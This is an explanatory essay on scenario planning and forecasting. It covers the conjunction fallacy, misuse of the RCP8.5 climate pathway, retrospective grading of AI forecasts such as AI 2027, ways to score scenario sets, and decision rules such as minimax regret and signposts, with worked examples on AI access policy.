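### Why a detailed story feels likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. The probability that A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B|A), which can't exceed P(A). But people often judge the longer story to be more likely, an error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year, and another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations was. The second group gave higher probabilities,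 although its question described only one of the ways relations could break down. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

A related finding, called the unpacking effect, is that people tend to judge an event more likely when they consider its parts separately. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 per cent. Naming the parts brings to mind cases that the general description does not, and a list of scenarios can easily have the same effect.

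The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored political experts' forecasts over two decades, found that scenario exercises could make experts less accurate. In one exercise, experts considered ways that Canada might break up, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta then considering joining the United States. According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, such exercises led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. The effect was strongest among "foxes", who draw on many ideas, when they judged their own speciality. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, avoided the error because they dismissed the odd stories. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, but they can also think of more ways for something to happen. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, says the danger in Tetlock's findings is that people give the alternatives probabilities that add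 up to more than one.

Suppose an expert first gives Quebec a 10 per cent chance of leaving Canada. The expert then reads four stories about how it might leave, and gives them 8, 7, 6 and 4 per cent. Those add up to 25 per cent, which makes 115 with the original 90 per cent for staying. Dividing everything by 1.15 brings the total back to 100 but raises the chance of leaving to about 22 per cent, more than twice the original estimate. It is safer to estimate the chance of leaving before reading the stories, then divide that figure among them and give a reason for any change to the total.

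The higher number can still be right. If the expert had overlooked a real route to secession, 10 per cent was too low. AI risk models can err in both directions, and nobody knows which error is larger. Unlisted routes to harm make the total too low, while vivid accounts of the listed ones can make it too high.

Schoemaker thinks the psychological benefit of scenarios may come from using one bias to offset another. People are too sure of the future they expect, and a detailed story makes a different future feel more likely than it is. That could help a manager who can imagine only one outcome, but the two biases may not be the same size. Tetlock's foxes, who were already considering many possibilities, may have ended up overestimating the likelihood of the futures the scenarios described.

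Reviews of the wider literature don't settle whether scenarios improve judgement. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of it describes how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely offers robust evidence. A European Environment Agency report examined 52 evaluations and also found a shortage of research. It warned that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if they are irrelevant to the people in charge or aren't part of how an organisation works. One field study linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, successful companies may just be more likely to do it. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that scenarios can change opinions but poor evidence that they make forecasts more accurate, and Tetlock's results suggest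 that they sometimes make them less accurate.

### A high case that became "business as usual"

Climate science shows how people can misuse a scenario after it is published. In 2011 researchers published details of four pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations, so that climate models could use the same inputs. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100. It assumes a population of about 12 billion, slow growth in incomes, modest improvements in technology, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. It was near the top of the range even among published scenarios without climate policy. Yet many scientific papers and news reports presented it as "business as usual", meaning the future to expect if nothing changed. Readers weren't entirely to blame, since Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed the pathway, had also used the phrase.

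Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 would generally require five times as much coal use by the end of the century, more than some estimates of how much coal can be extracted. Policies already in place pointed to about 3°C of warming, rather than nearly 5°C.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of the pathway's, and that it also best matched projected emissions until mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the mid-century match relied on high assumed emissions from land use, while projected emissions from fossil fuels were well below the pathway's.

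There are other reasons to keep a very high scenario. It makes the effects of warming easier to distinguish from natural variation, and thawing permafrost or other feedbacks could add greenhouse gases on top of human emissions. These are good reasons to use RCP8.5 as a stress test, but not as a forecast. The match up to 2020 doesn't make it a forecast either, because the pathways differ little in their early years. A study that treats RCP8.5 as business as usual, compares it with a low-emission future and credits the whole difference to climate policy will overstate what the policy achieves. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who design scenarios for the next generation of climate models, have since judged emissions that high to be implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions.

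### AI scenarios after the fact

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judged that someone who didn't check the date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. The story wrongly predicted that America would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, which happened in late 2022, and that AI would reach a human level in the board game Diplomacy in 2025, which happened in 2022. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda that did not appear. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so this is a friendly assessment. The story is also easy to single out in hindsight because it was successful, while the stories from 2021 that people have forgotten are harder to count.

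*AI 2027* has had a more systematic test, although its own writers did the grading. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means reality is on schedule and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. The overall pace in February was about 0.65. If the scenario has AI take over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, that pace would delay it to about 32 months after publication (21/0.65), in late 2027.

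The details were mixed:

- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 72 per cent to 74.5 per cent by mid-2025, when the scenario had 85 per cent.
- The leading American companies were at most about two months apart, while the scenario had the leader three to nine months ahead.
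- AI's time horizon for coding was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace or only 0.66 times, depending on whether the comparison used a typical run of the forecasting model or the graph that the group had originally published, which contained an error.

The overall figure also depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and counting all 15 equally would have raised the average pace from about 0.65 to 0.75.

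In August Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 0.7 to 0.9 times the scenario's pace. Events may have caught up a little, but the graders had also removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been badly wrong. They acknowledged several errors in the scenario's story. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario had assumed. The largest numerical error was in how much the public would care about AI, although the graders wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure it.

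By November the comparison had partly reversed. Using METR's estimate for Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by as much as *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. The scenario was therefore too fast on most measures but, if METR's estimate is right, too slow on the one that mattered most to its story.

A more serious weakness of using a single pace is that it treats the scenario's sequence of events as correct and adjusts only the timing, much as low, medium and high versions do. A late event lowers the pace, but no pace can be calculated for an event that will never happen. If China never merges its AI projects, the scenario will have been wrong about a cause, which a slower timeline can't correct.

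Grades can also go out of date quickly. In June 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* assessed an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and found AI revenue well short of the roughly $100 billion a year the essay had sketched. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that rate, although the essay's figure and the July figure may not cover the same companies.

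### Almost everyone expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

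| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
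| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. The 2054 date was the median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers. Less than two years later, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by its AI about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given such a result a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

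Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on total employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Todd's own forecast that the leading AI companies will have revenue of $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

### One surprise or a shared blind spot?

When several groups err in the same direction, they may have overlooked the same thing. But a single unexpected event can also cause this, even if the groups reasoned well.

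AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the two trends. Suppose a measure of AI ability will grow fourfold on the slow trend and sixteenfold on the fast one, and a forecaster who considers them equally likely predicts eightfold growth. If the fast trend continues, the prediction will be half the true figure. The forecaster will be too low on every similar question, as will everyone else who reasoned the same way, so we would learn little more from a hundred of these forecasts than from one.

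This excuses the central predictions but not the ranges that were too narrow. Anyone who thought the fast trend was as likely as the slow one should have allowed for sixteenfold growth. Todd scored five formal forecasts and found that three outcomes were within the stated range or on course to be, while two were far above it. The forecasts about mathematics are even harder to excuse, because most researchers expected the result to be decades away. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. If many others assumed the same, that was a shared blind spot.

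Todd also admits misreading the scale of the benchmarks. A rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a doubling, so at the same pace a score of 10 per cent would rise to 20, not 12. Forecasters could have caught this mistake before any new results came in. After correcting it and accepting the faster trend, Todd made more accurate forecasts.

Results for 2025 alone look much less one-sided. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent to a survey expected 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and the best score was 40.7. That was more than Todd later expected for the end of 2026. Respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, but seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified. These forecasters did not generally expect too little, and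 their success on FrontierMath shows that the result could be foreseen.

One surprise therefore explains many of the errors on benchmarks, while the mathematics forecasts suggest a real gap in how people thought about AI. After a single surprise, forecasters who have accepted the faster trend should make forecasts in the next round that are too high about as often as too low. If their forecasts are still mostly too low, something is still missing from their reasoning. An early sign of this is that even the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts were among the most aggressive, was surprised in November by how much AI was speeding up research.

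Company leaders had also been saying that progress would be faster, so not every forecast available to planners made this error. Planners had good reason to discount forecasts from people who sell AI, but excluding them altogether removed the ones that came closest.

### Scoring a set fairly

A set of scenarios is much harder to score than a forecast. Most sets have no probabilities, and their writers can say they never meant to predict anything. A scenario may also assume something that doesn't happen. For example, the world did adopt climate policies, so its emissions can't directly test RCP8.5, which describes a world without them. People may also read a scenario and act to prevent the future it describes.

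One fair test is whether reality fell inside the range of the set. But a wide enough range always passes, so the test should also count width. A standard formula for doing this is:

score = width + (2/α) × distance outside the range

Here α is the intended chance that the outcome falls outside the range, and a lower score is better. Suppose one scenario set has FrontierMath scores from 20 to 40 per cent, another has scores from 10 to 95, and each is supposed to include the outcome 80 per cent of the time. Then α is 0.2, and the score is the width of the range plus ten for every point by which the outcome falls outside it. If the outcome is 94, the narrow set scores 20 + 10 × 54 = 560 and the wide one scores 85. If the outcome is 35, the narrow set scores 20 and the wide one still scores 85. Scenario writers who won't give probabilities for individual stories could still say how often they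 expect the whole range to include the outcome.

Checking one variable at a time can make the range test too easy to pass. If strong AI arrives and hardly anyone uses it, capability and adoption will each fall within the British set's ranges, but none of its five scenarios describes that world. The test should therefore also check whether any single scenario had roughly the right combination.

The other fair test is whether the set of scenarios named the causes that mattered, and the two tests can give opposite results. Todd argued in March 2025 that four things would keep driving progress: larger training runs on text, reinforcement learning, more computation for each answer, and software that lets AI act as an agent. All four did, so the causes were right even though the numbers were too low. RCP8.5 had nearly the right total for emissions up to 2020, but its later decades depend on a huge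 expansion of coal that now looks implausible. Shell's 1972 scenarios gave the right reason for an oil shortage but the wrong year. Polyscene correctly predicted that ships would avoid the Red Sea but gave the wrong reason.

A scenario that gets the cause right and the date wrong is usually more useful to a planner than the reverse. Someone who knows why a shortage might come can watch for signs of it and act early, while someone who has only a correct number will not know when it stops being correct. However, causes are easier to grade too generously, because a vague phrase such as "rising tension" can fit almost anything afterwards. Scenario writers should publish a list of their causes, along with what would count as each one happening, and let people outside the team grade them.

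## How should decisions be made from scenarios that disagree?

A planner can have a varied set of scenarios and still not know what to do, because the best policy in one may be the worst in another. If each scenario had a trustworthy probability, the planner could choose the policy with the best average result. But many scenario writers refuse to give probabilities. Some methods for choosing a policy work without them, although the choice then depends heavily on which scenarios are in the set.

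### The argument over the climate panel's scenarios

In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. In 2100, the world emits 5.2 billion tonnes of carbon in one of the main scenarios and 30 billion in another. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, the IPCC called the main scenarios "equally sound" but said this did not mean equally likely, and it gave no probabilities.

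Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that the first step is to assess how likely the warming is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios.

The best argument for Schneider's side is that people will use probabilities anyway. As the IPCC (2007) summarised it, if experts don't provide them, decision-makers will invent their own, without the techniques experts have for controlling well-known biases. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that many users of the emissions scenarios did this, either by counting scenarios or by treating every value in the range as equally likely. Counting scenarios makes a kind of future seem more likely if the writers happened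 to tell more stories about it.

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) gives the best argument against relying on experts' probabilities. These probabilities may describe the world badly, and people tend to treat any published distribution as a fact about the future. A government that acts on them may prepare for too narrow a range of outcomes. Publishing probabilities may not settle disagreements either, since decision-makers tend to believe the experts whose numbers suit their own values and priorities.

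Detailed scenarios raise another difficulty because the boundaries between them are unclear. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of all five of its AI scenarios, and perhaps to move from one to another. Their probabilities therefore need not add up to 100 per cent, and it would be hard to say afterwards which scenario had happened. The office also argues that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, can't be resolved by calculating probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations describes its scenarios as "not predictive".

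Both organisations still judged likelihood when they dropped futures they thought unlikely or unrealistic. The British report also says that commercial and security pressures drive rapid adoption "in most futures", which a busy reader could easily take to mean "probably".

*Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when scenarios mainly project one quantity, and weakest when they tell complex stories. The case is also stronger for a large and varied audience, which can't question the writers directly as a few officials working closely with them can. Published AI scenarios are complex stories for a large audience, so they need a compromise. Their writers could give probabilities for the measurable parts, such as the length of task AI can complete in 2030, and say in words which stories they find more likely. Giving no indication of likelihood isn't neutral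 if users then weight all the stories equally. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) uses experts' judgements to show that equal weights can be wrong.

### Starting from the policy

In the usual procedure, which Lempert and colleagues call "predict-then-act", experts settle the probabilities and the planner then picks the policy with the best expected result. Robust decision making reverses the order. The analyst starts with the available policies and uses a computer to test them in many futures, each based on a different guess about how the world works. The aim is a policy that does well compared with the alternatives in most of these futures. The analyst then uses scenario discovery to describe the futures where that policy fails, and looks for an inexpensive way to protect against them. The analyst considers probabilities last,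 by asking how likely those failures would have to be to make another policy better.

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes using this approach for AI, with adaptive policies and thousands of generated scenarios. For example, suppose a government has to decide who may use the most capable AI systems. As Barak's essay pointed out, restricting access keeps these systems from terrorists but also helps a small group gain power over everyone else. The government could restrict access, spread it widely, or restrict only the most dangerous abilities, and it scores each policy in three scenarios. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best policy for that scenario.

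| Policy | Terrorists seek weapons | A small group seeks power | AI spreads slowly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | 8 (0) | 1 (7) | 4 (3) | 7 |
| Spread access | 1 (7) | 8 (0) | 7 (0) | 7 |
| Mixed policy | 6 (2) | 6 (2) | 6 (1) | **2** |

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the mixed policy, which is not the best in any scenario but always scores within two points of the best.

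The government can also work out which probabilities would change this choice. The mixed policy has the best average score whenever the probability of the terrorism scenario is between 29 and 50 per cent, however the rest is divided between the other two scenarios. Restriction is best above 71 per cent, and spreading access is best below 17 per cent. Between 17 and 29 per cent, and between 50 and 71 per cent, the best policy depends on how the rest is divided. Two advisers who put the probability at 30 and 45 per cent therefore don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should recommend the mixed policy.

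### One more scenario

Now suppose somebody adds a fourth scenario, in which anyone with access to a capable system can make a virus that kills millions. Restriction scores 9 and the other two policies score 0. The largest regrets become 7 for restriction, 9 for spreading access and 9 for the mixed policy, so restriction wins. The decision to include the fourth scenario determined the policy, even though nobody learned anything new about the first three.

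Minimax regret gives this scenario the same influence whether its chance is one in three or one in a million, while an average weights it by its probability. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, restriction has a higher average score than the mixed policy only if the fourth scenario's chance is above about 16 per cent. This is a strong reason to want at least a rough probability. The advisers can argue over whether the chance is above or below 16 per cent instead of whether the scenario belongs in the set.

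The result can also depend on which policies are compared. We can return to the first three scenarios and add an emergency plan that scores 14 against a small group seeking power and 0 in the other two. The plan loses, with a largest regret of 8, but it raises the best possible score against the small group, which increases the mixed policy's largest regret from 2 to 8. Spreading access now wins because its largest regret is still 7.

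An older rule, called max-min, chooses the policy with the best worst score. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, describes this rule as often too conservative. For example, suppose we add a hopeless scenario to the original three, in which spreading access scores 1 and the other policies score 0. Max-min now chooses spreading access, because its worst score is 1 and theirs is 0, even though policy hardly matters in that scenario. Minimax regret still chooses the mixed policy.

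### A hundred climate models

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues applied minimax regret on a much larger scale in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026). They combined published components into 100 climate-economy models with different structures, calculated the best emissions policy for each, and tested every policy in every model. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The policy that maximises average welfare, with all 100 models weighted equally, ends them nearly 30 years later.

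Minimising regret favours fast emissions cuts because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting that much too little. In the worst cases, it caused about 15 times as much. The largest regrets came mainly from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth.

Such models have the same effect as the virus scenario in the example. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that they found few usable models of what cutting emissions costs, so their set covers severe climate damage much more thoroughly than very expensive cuts. More models in which cuts are very expensive might have pushed the answer the other way.

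Aversion to the worst case doesn't fully explain the 30-year gap, either. Minimising the average regret instead of the largest regret also leads to 2050. But with equal weights and a single measure of welfare, the policy with the lowest average regret is always the one with the highest average welfare. The difference between the average-regret and equal-weights results must therefore have another cause, such as the units of regret or the absence of the equal-weights policy from the 100 candidates.

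Lempert and colleagues admit that their approach is in many ways more subjective than predict-then-act, because analysts choose the models, the ranges and the policies. They suggest that reviewers ask which plausible models or policies the analysts left out that could make the recommended policy fail. They also think predict-then-act is probably more useful when science can define the limits of a problem, or when there are few ways to guard against several dangers at once.

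### Signposts

A planner can leave part of the decision until there is a signpost, which is an observation that would show which scenario is under way. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), one of the actions the British report recommends to departments is to work out what they would need to measure to know which future they were moving towards.

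A good signpost is an event that is much more likely in one scenario than in the others. Suppose the three original scenarios are equally likely, and that an attempted biological attack using AI within two years has an 80 per cent chance in the terrorism scenario and a 20 per cent chance in each of the others. If an attempt happens, the probability of the terrorism scenario rises from 33 to 67 per cent, and restriction has the best average score. If none happens, the probability falls to 11 per cent, and spreading access has the best average score. The government should therefore start with the mixed policy and decide now what it will do in each case.

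That plan works only if the government can still change course. It can restrict access to a system that runs on a company's computers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. If the mixed policy lets companies publish their most capable systems, the signpost may come too late. Signposts for the speed of progress may also come late, because steady and accelerating growth look alike at first.

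### Questions that would change an estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of finding good signposts (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). The final outcome it studied was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance of extinction, named earlier events that would change that estimate, and said by how much. Each event had to have at least a 10 per cent chance of happening, in some cases given an earlier event in the tree. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

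They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change the estimate. Suppose a forecaster puts the final outcome at 2 per cent, and an event with a 10 per cent chance of happening would raise that estimate to 10 per cent. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate falls to about 1.1 per cent. The expected change is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.89, or about 1.6 percentage points. An event that would raise the estimate to 50 per cent but has only a one in a thousand chance of happening would be far more alarming, but it is less useful to monitor because the expected change is only about 0.1 points.

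Eight superforecasters rated a selection of the new questions and the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One of the new questions is whether AI systems will, for example, keep at least 5 per cent of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

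These results come from very few people, and some of their forecasts took under a minute. The popular questions were also easy to outperform, since nobody had designed them to predict extinction. The method measures what forecasters think would change their minds, which may differ from what should. Even the best question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response, would resolve only about 6 per cent of the uncertainty, and only after many people had died.

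Both the experts and the superforecasters valued questions about concrete harm, but the experts seemed to care more about whether developers had aligned AI with human aims. All the experts who rated questions were very worried about AI, while the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so it is unclear whether expertise or worry explains the difference. A government that tracks only the questions that one group values may find that the answers don't persuade the other group.

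Anyone can now use Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) to forecast how likely four of the events are, and how likely extinction is if each one does or doesn't happen.

Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed in 2020 that planners write several scenarios and attach to each a cluster of short-term forecasting questions whose answers would suggest that it is coming. As forecasters update their answers, planners can see which scenario is becoming more likely without anyone estimating the probability of a whole scenario. Clusters can mislead if their questions overlap. Forecasters should answer before reading the scenarios, so that vivid stories don't inflate their probabilities.

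### Who chooses the scenarios

In the worked example, a company that sells access to its AI systems would gain if the government added the virus scenario, because restriction would then be the preferred policy, and it would hold back rivals who give their systems away. A company that publishes its systems would gain if the government left the scenario out. Both could honestly argue that their own set of scenarios was more realistic.

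The groups that publish scenario sets have less obvious interests, but they still decide what counts as important. CFG wrote for policymakers and chose its "must-have" scenarios through internal discussion. It acknowledges that judgements of plausibility and relevance vary from person to person. CFG also belonged to the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group founded by Convergence Analysis, where researchers from civil society organisations criticise one another's scenarios. This exchange probably adds to the overlap between published sets.

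The British report suggests asking how people elsewhere in the world would read the scenarios and whether they would prefer a different future. Letting them add their own scenarios would be better still. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues for using several models and including the public in the deliberation. The government in the example could let each affected group add one scenario, then publish how likely each scenario would have to be to change the decision. A group could still propose a far-fetched scenario, but everyone would see how much the decision depended on it.

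### When a scenario changes what happens

People may read a scenario and act on it, which can make it more or less likely to come true. A story about an AI race with China could persuade the American government to race, or to negotiate. *Global-Change Scenarios* considers self-defeating scenarios more plausible than self-fulfilling ones, at least for emissions. It expects either effect to matter only if the scenario strongly influences its readers and they strongly influence the outcome. A handful of companies and two governments have far more control over advanced AI than any single country has over global emissions, so AI scenarios could affect events more than climate scenarios do. There is no good evidence yet that *AI 2027* or any other AI scenario has had such an effect.

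Some critics argue against giving probabilities because a published probability could change the behaviour it describes. *Global-Change Scenarios* replies that a scenario without a probability still implies that the future it describes is likely enough to matter. But it accepts the concern for scenarios written in close consultation with national policymakers, who can act on what they read.

Writers therefore have to decide which reactions to include. *Global-Change Scenarios* warns against a circular argument in which officials assume strict climate policies, see moderate emissions in every scenario, and conclude that strict policies are unnecessary. People who can't influence emissions, such as port managers, should include the policies that others are likely to adopt. The same distinction applies to AI. The British scenarios leave out new British policy, which suits a minister deciding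 what that policy should be. A hospital preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks has no say in national policy, so it should add the government's likely response to the scenarios before using them.

Planners can also try to make a scenario come true. The British report recommends "backcasting", in which a team picks a desirable future and works back from 2030 to find the steps that would lead there. It also recommends that departments ask whether their own proposals make some scenarios more likely. In the worked example, the government treated the chance that a small group would seek power as fixed. But restricting access could tempt such a group to seek power, and the scores in the table would then understate the risk of restriction.
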